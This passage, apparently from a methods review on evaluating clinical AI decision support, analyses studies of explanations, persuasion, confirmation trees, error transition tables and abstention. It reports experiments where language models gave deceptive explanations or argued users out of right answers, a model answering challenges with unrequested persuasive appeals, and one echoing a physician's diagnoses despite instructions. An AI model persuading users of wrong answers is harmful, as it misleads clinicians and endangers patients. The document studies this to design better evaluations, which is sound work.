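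Physicians given the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because a case-by-case rating could help users decide which advice to doubt, whereas a general warning does not.

The overall score doesn't show how physicians' performance changed on sound and flawed recommendations separately. With three of each, a gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of 15.2 points on the flawed cases and no change on the sound ones. It could equally mean a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones, if some lights made physicians doubt good advice. A hospital would want to know which happened, especially if most of the advice its doctors see is right. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't separate their effects.

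The planted errors may also have made the ratings look better than they would in use. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers, so other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make the same one and give the answer a green light. Evaluators should repeat the test with natural errors before a hospital relies on such ratings.

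### Combining independent answers

Another option is to use a procedure that doesn't require people to judge advice. Berger and colleagues studied one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers compared the confirmation tree with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 human decisions about subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake hotel reviews and deepfake videos. The confirmation tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data (95% credible interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also did better than advice with explanations in most comparisons.

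It did *worse* when the AI was wrong, however, by about 12 points. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. From the published switch rates, we can work out roughly what this means per 1,000 cases:

| | AI gives advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| First person wrong, AI right | 210 | 210 |
| AI's right answer prevails | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
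| First person right, AI wrong | 130 | 130 |
| AI's wrong answer prevails | 26 (20%) | 69 (53%) |
| Net gain in right answers | 45 | 80 |
| *d′* | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| *c* | 0.63 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary advice both to people being poor at telling right advice from wrong and to their taking too little advice. On these pooled figures, the confirmation tree helps mainly with the second problem, since its *d′* is barely higher but the AI's answer prevails far more often. When the AI is wrong and the first person is right, the second person is right only 47% of the time, probably because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

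A hospital that counts all errors equally should prefer the confirmation tree. Compared with ordinary advice, the tree corrects 78 more errors but induces 43 more, measured against the first person's own answer. If the hospital considers an induced error more than about 1.8 times as bad as other errors, it should prefer ordinary advice. The choice between systems B and C involves the same trade-off.

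The results of a confirmation tree depend heavily on who the second person is. In the five studies where the same people answered with and without AI, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better in a confirmation tree with a highly accurate second person than they did with AI advice. When the second person also came from the least accurate third, they did about 1 point worse than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore ask senior staff to settle disagreements.

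In the datasets, the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Finding one may be feasible for mammograms but not for a nurse alone on a ward at night. The data also don't show that the procedure works in practice, because the researchers combined answers that people had already given. People who know that an AI will check their answer might take less care over it.

### When the AI criticises the user's answer

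*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to respond to the user's own reasoning. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six cases from the earlier GPT-4 diagnosis trial. The model gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and listed the evidence for and against each. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other group saw them afterwards.

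Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% when they used conventional resources. The model alone scored 87%. In the original trial, access to ordinary GPT-4 raised scores by only 2 points, and Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the new design.

That may be right, but the comparison is between two trials with different people. Only 8% of the physicians in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the old one. The new trial also told physicians to paste the whole case into the chat, which would by itself keep them from leaving out important facts. A third group that pasted in the whole case but received an ordinary answer would show whether the criticism adds anything. The 75% baseline is also not fully independent, because it comes from the first answers of the group that then saw the AI's opinion. Some of that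 group's improvement could come from having a second look.

Because those physicians answered before and after using GPT-4, the trial shows changes in both directions. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which graders marked out of four, 52 scores rose, by a total of 102 points, and 12 (8%) fell, by a total of 13. That is a good ratio, but GPT-4 handled the six cases well and the trial included only its natural errors, not planted ones. Physicians therefore had few chances to abandon a right answer because of a convincing criticism.

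The physicians influenced the model too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% when it wasn't. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. A model that repeats a doctor's mistake falsely reassures her, and counting how often doctors change their answers won't reveal this, because she has no reason to change hers. Evaluators can detect it by running the model on each case with and without the doctor's answer and checking how often her wrong diagnosis appears only when the model was given it.

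## Testing whether explanations and dialogue persuade people of wrong answers

A nurse who would ignore a falsely low score on its own might believe it if it came with a paragraph describing six hours of stable blood pressure and a falling fever.

### Holding the recommendation fixed

To measure persuasion, evaluators give two groups the same cases with the same recommendations and change only how the software presents them. They then report two results:

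*effect when right = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it, on cases where the advice is right*

*effect when wrong = the same difference, on cases where the advice is wrong*

Evaluations need to report how explanations affect people's accuracy both when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an explanation that raises accuracy by 4 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 20 points when the advice is wrong still raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

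This test uses the bare recommendation as its baseline, so it measures only the harm that the explanation adds. Evaluators still need the switch rates to measure the harm the recommendation does by itself.

Besides explanations, evaluators should test the confidence the AI states, whether its advice comes before or after the user's own judgement, and how it replies when a user challenges it. They can vary explanation, stated confidence and order in one experiment with eight groups, in which every nurse contributes to all three comparisons. To detect a rise in the harmful-switch rate from 40% to 50%, they need about 385 chances for a harmful switch on each side of a comparison, and more if each nurse supplies several. They need a separate design to test replies to challenges, because only some users challenge the advice.

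Keeping a language model's recommendation fixed can be hard, because asking the model to reason at length may change its answer. Evaluators can generate each recommendation once and then ask for an explanation of it, or they can generate answers in every format and keep only the cases where the answers agree.

They should also measure how sure users are, because a nurse who decides to wait but feels uneasy will probably check the patient again after half an hour, while one who feels certain may not. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with AI that gave none. That helps patients only if confidence rises more on right diagnoses than on wrong ones. In three experiments on explanations from language models, Cohen, Feng and Bloch found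 that trust, confidence and perceived clarity were poor predictors of how well people performed with the AI.

### Medical students with GPT-4o

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran this kind of test with 257 medical students in the clinical years of their training in Wuhan. Each student read 15 patient descriptions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each patient, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. They earned more if they put more weight on the correct drug. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the 817 questions from which the researchers drew the cases. The students had averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

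The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. The advice came with or without a paragraph of medical reasoning, and it named either one drug or two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate.

| Average probability put on the correct drug | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
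| Two drugs with probabilities, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

With the two formats combined, explanations added 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7) and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). The published net gain of 3.3 points is correct, since 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3. With effects of this size, the explanations would do net harm only if the AI were wrong more than 56% of the time, or if the hospital gave a point lost to wrong advice more than about 3.5 times the weight of a point gained from right advice.

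The 4.9-point loss is a drop in the probability students assigned to the correct drug. A student who goes from 60% to 51% would still prescribe it, so the loss doesn't mean five more wrong prescriptions per hundred.

The average loss is small partly because, judging from the published averages, only about three in ten of the students who received wrong advice had favoured the correct drug to begin with. Those students put 35.7% on the correct drug after a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and 21.3% after one with an explanation. Explanations helped almost as much when students who had started with the wrong drug received right advice. These students put 74.6% on the correct drug without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

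The explanation moved students about 14 points towards GPT-4o's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. We would expect this result if explanations make people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Students also became more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by how far each student concentrated the 100 points on one drug. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations raised this measure from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale from 0.2 to 1, roughly equivalent to raising the share of points on a single drug from 91% to 94%.

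Khanna and colleagues attribute the results to language models producing equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers. Their mathematical model assumes this, but the experiment did not measure how convincing the explanations were. An evaluator could check by asking doctors who don't know the correct answers to rate how convincing each explanation is.

### Stated probabilities

In the Wuhan experiment, when GPT-4o was wrong, explanations reduced performance by 6.6 points if its advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points if it named one drug. Many researchers have hoped that showing the AI's uncertainty would protect users from its mistakes, but Khanna and colleagues conclude that an explanation can turn that uncertainty into false certainty.

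The evidence for this is weak. The loss of 6.6 points was statistically significant and the loss of 3.1 was not, but the difference between them is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also started from a higher figure. Relative to the starting figures, explanations reduced the weight on the correct drug by 36% with probabilities and by 30% without them.

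The table also suggests that showing probabilities helped. When GPT-4o was wrong, students who saw probabilities and no explanation did best of the four groups. Students who saw probabilities with an explanation still did slightly better than those who saw one drug and no explanation. But the format with probabilities also named a second drug, which may sometimes have been the correct one. A cleaner test of stated confidence would compare "atorvastatin" with "atorvastatin, 70% likely".

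Probabilities can help users tell right advice from wrong only if they are higher when the advice is right, and GPT-4o's were barely higher. In the 52% of cases that passed the researchers' threshold for high confidence, it was right 74.4% of the time, only one percentage point above its overall accuracy. The students could not have learned much from these probabilities about which advice to trust. Evaluators should check whether a model's probabilities are informative on past cases before recruiting participants, because uninformative probabilities aren't worth testing as a safeguard.

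Better probabilities may well help. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tasks, completing visual patterns, people who saw the model's predicted probabilities were more accurate and recovered from more of its errors than people who saw explanations.

### Who should get explanations

Khanna and colleagues also found that explanations produced a net gain of 9.9 points for less competent but confident students, and a net loss of 0.7 points for competent students who were unsure of themselves. When GPT-4o was wrong, the competent but unsure students lost 12.4 points. These subgroups are small and the analysis was exploratory, so the figures are better treated as a hypothesis.

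The hypothesis is plausible, because only someone who would have been right can be talked out of a right answer. But the most competent quarter of students still chose the correct drug more often after wrong advice with an explanation (15.5%) than the least competent quarter did after wrong advice without one (9.2%).

The paper also estimates that explaining all advice would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, while explaining it only to less competent physicians would be worth $2.59 billion. These estimates assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year, a cost of $11,000 per error, and physicians who respond as the students did. They also appear to contain two mistakes. One is that the $1.82 billion figure is a hundred times too small, because a gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses would avoid 16.5 million errors, which at $11,000 each comes to about $182 billion.

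The comparison between the two policies also looks wrong. The $2.59 billion figure is based on a 4.7-point gain, which is the average among the less competent half, who would receive the explanations. The other half would gain nothing, so the average gain across everyone would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining all advice. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer the selective policy.

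Khanna and colleagues suspect that practising physicians, being short of time, would be more susceptible than students. Experiments with skin images suggest the opposite.

### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested both the public and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

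In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2. All participants saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

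| Change from unaided accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The gain of 13 points and the loss of 21 that Columbia DBMI highlights include the effect of the prediction itself. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right on ten images in twelve, the net gain was 2.9 points. These results are close to those from Wuhan, despite the different task and participants.

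The explanations rarely invented features. In one case, the AI had labelled an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation matched the mole's real irregularities to the criteria for melanoma. A lay reader could see in the photograph that the mole's two halves didn't match and take this as confirmation of the label. Lay people also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

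In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images, a much harder task. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone seemed to help most. Physicians who also saw written explanations gained 8.1 points less, though this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4). Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any of the four formats.

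Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from wrong explanations. In an MIT News article (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*), the lead author says that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the explanation to form one.

This may be right, but the experiment had little chance of detecting harm to the physicians. Together they saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they were as inaccurate without help on those images as on the others, the wrong predictions could have changed only about 40 right answers to wrong ones, or about ten in each format.

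A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong advice. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. To settle the question, evaluators would need to show physicians wrong advice on many cases they usually diagnose correctly, which is one reason to sort test cases by how well people do on them without AI.

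Written explanations had one benefit for physicians, which was to make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. If this result holds up, explanations could help doctors decide when to refer a patient, even if they don't improve diagnosis. But when the AI was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

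### Advice before or after the user's own judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Half gave their own answer first, and half saw the prediction from the start. To equalise effort, the second group then reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden.

Physicians appeared to defer more when the advice came first, especially with written explanations, which saw the share of "deferential" physicians rise by 19 points. But each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so that rise represents roughly four people. Among lay people the average rise was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Accuracy in the final round was about the same in both orders for both groups.

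The measure of deference is also flawed. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right on an image that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignores the AI completely but is bad at the task will often meet that definition. This is a particular problem for the physicians, who were usually wrong without the AI. Because the definition selects people who do badly, it also undermines the finding that deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

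In the trial where GPT-4 criticised physicians' reasoning, scores were slightly higher when the AI's diagnoses came first. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4 did well on that trial's cases, and early advice probably helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to randomise the order both for cases where the advice is right and for cases where it is wrong.

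They should also record how long each order takes. Zewe reports the researchers' suggestion that systems could make users give a diagnosis first. This seems practical for a doctor looking at one photograph, but a nurse with twenty patients might type anything that unlocks the score, and her own judgement would then not protect patients from a wrong one.

### When the format changes the advice

The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each (2,020 assessments). Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked unaided, and the others received one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible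 diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than those given the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those given the list.

But GPT-4's diagnoses also differed between formats. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. The difference between the first two could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant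 effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the format could matter most. In a regression that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain output and 80.0% with a list of alternative diagnoses. The paper suggests that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's mistakes, but these rates don't show that. The high rate for the list is surprising, since alternatives ought to prompt doubt, but GPT-4 was wrong on a different set of cases in each format, which may explain some of the difference.

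The unadjusted comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing between products. If asking for reasoning makes the model more accurate, patients benefit whether or not the reasoning persuades anyone. But an evaluator can't determine from this comparison how much of the improvement came from better advice and how much from better presentation.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the explanations but kept the advice the same. They asked GPT-4o to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, and selected cases where it made the same prediction under every prompt. The 320 lay participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants made 20 decisions and learned after each one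 whether they had been right.

Explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but didn't significantly change their accuracy. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people per presentation could easily miss. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

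### What could account for the differences

When the advice is equally accurate, none of these experiments gives clear evidence that explanations help people reject wrong recommendations. Explanations made wrong advice more harmful in the Wuhan experiment and among lay people looking at skin, but made little measurable difference to the physicians and radiologists.

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A radiologist has seen hundreds of enhancing lesions and can compare a sentence about one with the scan. But the experts also did different tasks from the lay people and students, so the effects of expertise and task are hard to separate. Only the dermatology comparison of physicians with medical students held the task constant.

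Experiments by Cohen and colleagues show that the effect of explanations depends on the task itself. When people completed visual patterns, explanations raised their confidence but didn't make them more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone, and made it much harder for them to recover from the AI's errors. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, explanations from language models led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of expert-written explanations.

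A likely reason is that some explanations are easier to check. A logic problem states all its premises in words, so a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text. A visual pattern is also fully visible, but a sentence about rotating shapes is hard to match to the picture. The drug explanations in Wuhan relied on treatment guidelines that a student might not know, so reading the explanations carefully would not have exposed a wrong threshold.

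Evaluators can test this by showing nurses a falsely low score with one of two equally long explanations. One group sees an explanation containing a false statement that the chart contradicts, such as "breathing rate stable" beside a column of rising numbers. A second group sees an explanation containing only true statements, with the wrong conclusion drawn from them. If nurses reject the score much more often when the chart contradicts the explanation, they are checking the explanation against the chart, and explanations that cite checkable facts could make the system safer. If both groups accept the score equally often, the explanations mainly reassure them. A third group with no explanation would show whether either version is better than the score alone.

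The format of an explanation affects how easily users can check it. A heat map directs users back to the image, while a paragraph is something they can read instead of looking at the image. In the skin experiment with lay people, heat maps increased the harm from wrong predictions and the benefit from right ones by less than one point each.

### Arguments meant to mislead

The explanations in the student, skin and radiology experiments supported whatever answer the AI had reached, and nobody had asked the AI to mislead. Marusich and colleagues asked for persuasive language, but only in support of GPT-4o's own prediction. Two other experiments tested deliberate persuasion towards answers the researchers knew were wrong.

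In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate the truth of 20 trivia statements or news headlines, then revise their ratings if they wished after seeing feedback from an AI. Some people saw only a label of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation for the label. Each person received both honest and deceptive feedback. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did.

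Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, but falsehoods may not be easier to argue for. People who already rate a true headline as true have more room to change their rating when deceptive feedback contradicts them than when honest feedback agrees with them. Evaluators should therefore compare people who start equally far from the AI's answer.

People found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the conclusion, which suggests that they check arguments to some extent. This checking won't protect them from a valid argument with a false premise.

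Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested whether conversation could change people's quiz answers. In February 2025, they recruited 1,242 people in the United States for a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. The best quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses of £10, twice the basic payment.

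Claude persuaded people to choose its assigned answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, participants scored higher when Claude steered them towards right answers and lower when it steered them towards wrong ones.

The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, can talk people out of right answers when instructed to. The experiment doesn't measure persuasion separately from deference, because nobody received the same answers without an argument. Some quiz takers may have switched just because their partner seemed to know. The rules also banned web searches, and many questions were about obscure or invented names, so people had little to check the arguments against.

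In one respect, these results may understate how persuasive ordinary decision support can be when it is wrong, even though it isn't designed to mislead. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, while a nurse using a system that her hospital has bought and approved has less reason to be suspicious.

### When the user pushes back

A user who doubts a deterioration score can look at its inputs, but a user who doubts a language model's recommendation can ask the model to justify it. If the recommendation is wrong, the model can reply with new arguments for the same wrong answer.

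MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business decisions. When the consultants tried to validate its output, the model responded with persuasive appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. The consultants were using the model to do a task, not taking part in an experiment in deliberate persuasion, so the study is more relevant to decision support than the quiz. It is also more worrying, because asking a system for its reasons is a natural way to check it.

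Those tactics do harm only when the model is wrong and the user gives in. To measure this, evaluators should wait until a user challenges a recommendation, record her decision and confidence, and then randomise the reply. Comparing users who challenge the advice with users who don't would not work, because those who challenge it already have doubts. One group of challengers could see the recommendation repeated without argument, a second group could see a full defence of it, and a third could see the facts against it. Suppose 100 nurses in each group rightly challenge a low score, and 30 give in after the repetition but 50 after the defence. The arguments would then have persuaded 20 more nurses of a wrong answer.

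In a free conversation, some models change their recommendation when users object. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of persuasion has to keep the recommendation the same in every reply. To test the product as people will use it, she should let the recommendation change and record both the model's last recommendation and the user's final decision.

The same test needs cases where the user is wrong to object. Suppose nurses challenge 40 recommendations, of which 25 are right. A system that always backs down would withdraw its support for all 40. If the nurses then followed their own view each time, they would make 25 errors, compared with 15 if they had accepted every recommendation.

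## Finding out which errors have changed

Nurses using a deterioration score could make fewer mistakes overall but miss more emergencies, if the score mainly reduces unnecessary calls. Evaluators can detect this only if they record the type of each mistake and whether it would have happened without the score.

### The transition table

When nurses judge the same cases with and without the score, each case has one of four outcomes. The nurse may be right both times. She may be wrong only without the score (a corrected error) or wrong only with it (an induced error). Or she may be wrong both times, so that the error persists. In an invented example, nurses judge 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are deteriorating:

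| | Deteriorating | Stable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 66 | 786 | 852 |
| Corrected errors | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Induced errors | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Persisting errors | 12 | 50 | 62 |
| Total errors without the score | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total errors with the score | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Not calling the doctor about a deteriorating patient is a false negative, and calling about a stable patient is a false positive. Accuracy rises from 89% to 90%, but nurses miss 26 deteriorating patients instead of 20.

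Evaluators should then split the errors by severity. Suppose 5 of the 14 induced misses, but none of the 8 corrected ones, involve patients who later need intensive care. The score then does more harm than you would expect from the net rise of six misses. The harm weights in the safety claim will reflect this only if evaluators count the severe cases separately.

Splitting the induced misses by patient group can reveal their cause. Suppose 20 of the deteriorating patients take beta blockers, and nurses working alone would recognise 16 of those and 64 of the other 80. If 11 of the 14 induced misses are in patients on beta blockers, the score has caused nurses to miss 11 of the 16 patients they would have recognised in that group (69%), compared with 3 of 64 (5%) in the rest. The hospital could consider hiding the score only for patients on beta blockers.

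Evaluators can't estimate error rates precisely in small groups. If they have 20 chances to see an induced miss in a group and see none, the true rate could still be 14%, because at that rate they would see none about one time in twenty. They should pick a few groups in advance where the AI seems most likely to fail, and collect extra cases from those groups.

Evaluators can also change the patient's demographic group while keeping the medical problem the same. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US physicians planned care for a patient with chest pain before and after seeing AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician a video of either a white man or a Black woman. Evaluators could make a separate transition table for each version of the patient, but with about 25 physicians per version, chance could easily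 produce a difference between the tables.

Errors that persist after the advice also matter, because a low score may reassure a nurse who has already wrongly decided to wait. Evaluators should therefore record whether the advice was right in each case, to separate errors that right advice failed to correct from those that wrong advice may have reinforced.

### When different people supply the two conditions

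A trial with separate groups reveals only the net change, so evaluators can't fill in the table directly. In the example, they would know only that nurses missed 20 of 100 deteriorating patients without the score and 26 with it. If the groups are large and similar, they can still calculate limits:

*fewest possible induced errors = assisted errors − unaided errors (or zero, if that is negative)*

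*most possible induced errors = assisted errors or unaided right answers, whichever is smaller*

Here the score induced at least 6 misses, if it corrected none of the nurses' own 20, and at most 26, if it corrected all of them.

Splitting the cases into groups can raise the lower limit on the number of induced misses. Suppose misses rise from 4 to 14 among patients on beta blockers and fall from 16 to 12 among the others. The score must have induced at least 10 misses in the beta-blocker group, so the minimum for the whole ward is 10 instead of 6.

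Cases that nearly everyone gets right alone give the tightest limits on the share of people misled. If 98% of unaided nurses would call the doctor about a certain patient and only 70% call after seeing a falsely low score, the score has misled between 28% and 30% of them. An evaluator who can only compare separate groups, one with the aid and one without, should include many such cases.

Computer-aided mammography is an early example of software changing radiologists' errors in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, compared US screening centres before and after they adopted it, using mammograms from 1998 to 2002. Among women without cancer, the share whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The number of cancers they found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. If the women screened before and after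 were alike, the software caused at least 30 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. An evaluation based only on cancers found would have missed this increase, which was the software's main effect. The software is now obsolete, so the figures are of little use for judging current systems.

### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Hiding the score for patients on beta blockers would be a simple form of selective prediction, in which an AI abstains where its output is likely to do harm. Jabbour and colleagues tested selective prediction in the same experiment that the earlier break-even figures came from. In it, 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on 45 real patients.

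Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. Clinicians therefore made three decisions per patient: whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. The AI, trained on chest X-rays and patient records, scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced only the predictions that the researchers had identified as likely to mislead. The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

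| | Without AI | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without the condition (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated with the condition (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

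Abstention eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that were present, about the same share as when they saw the wrong predictions. Missed treatment may be the worse error in acute respiratory failure, because delaying antibiotics for a severe infection can do more harm than giving them unnecessarily.

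Treatment accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not a statistically significant change, but missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. A study that tested only accuracy could therefore have reported that abstention was harmless.

Abstention looks even better in the diagnostic results, where it returned accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, almost exactly to the unaided level. But false positives were 7 points lower than without AI, and false negatives were 7 points higher. Neither change was statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the treatment results, but the pattern is the same.

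The published percentages can't be turned back into a transition table. If clinicians had a false positive rate of 41% and a false negative rate of 42%, their accuracy should be between 58% and 59%, not 55%. The figures don't match because each comes from a separate statistical model, which adjusts for differences between patients and clinicians. Evaluators should publish the raw counts as well.

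### Why clinicians missed more when the AI abstained

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. For example, someone who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think less about pneumonia.

The first explanation would mean that instructions had little effect, because clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm before starting that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves.

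An evaluator could separate the explanations by varying what the screen shows. One group could see the existing message and a second could see "not assessed: check for pneumonia yourself". For a third group, the software could hide all three predictions whenever it abstained on one. If only the third group stopped missing treatments, the predictions left on the screen would be the likely cause of the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong output.

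Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so fatigue or haste later in the session could explain the extra missed treatments. That seems unlikely, because clinicians did not miss more treatments where the AI's predictions were mostly right. Having a group work through all nine cases without AI would show whether fatigue or haste was the cause.

Overall treatment accuracy was still highest with abstention. On the predictions that were mostly right, accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% with abstention. Weighting by the 107 mostly right and 28 mostly wrong predictions gives overall accuracy of about 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively. A hospital could reasonably choose abstention if it knows about the extra missed treatments and looks for ways to prevent them.

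Abstention may or may not have increased the total number of missed treatments. Where the AI's predictions stayed visible, the share of conditions that clinicians left untreated fell from 15% to 11%, though this could be due to chance. If both measured changes are accurate, abstention increased the total only if the AI withheld its predictions for more than about 27% of the conditions actually present.

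### What simulations of abstention leave out

Developers usually evaluate selective prediction without watching anyone use it. They collect clinicians' unaided decisions and the AI's predictions on the same cases, then calculate how a combined system would perform. They use the clinician's decision wherever the AI would abstain.

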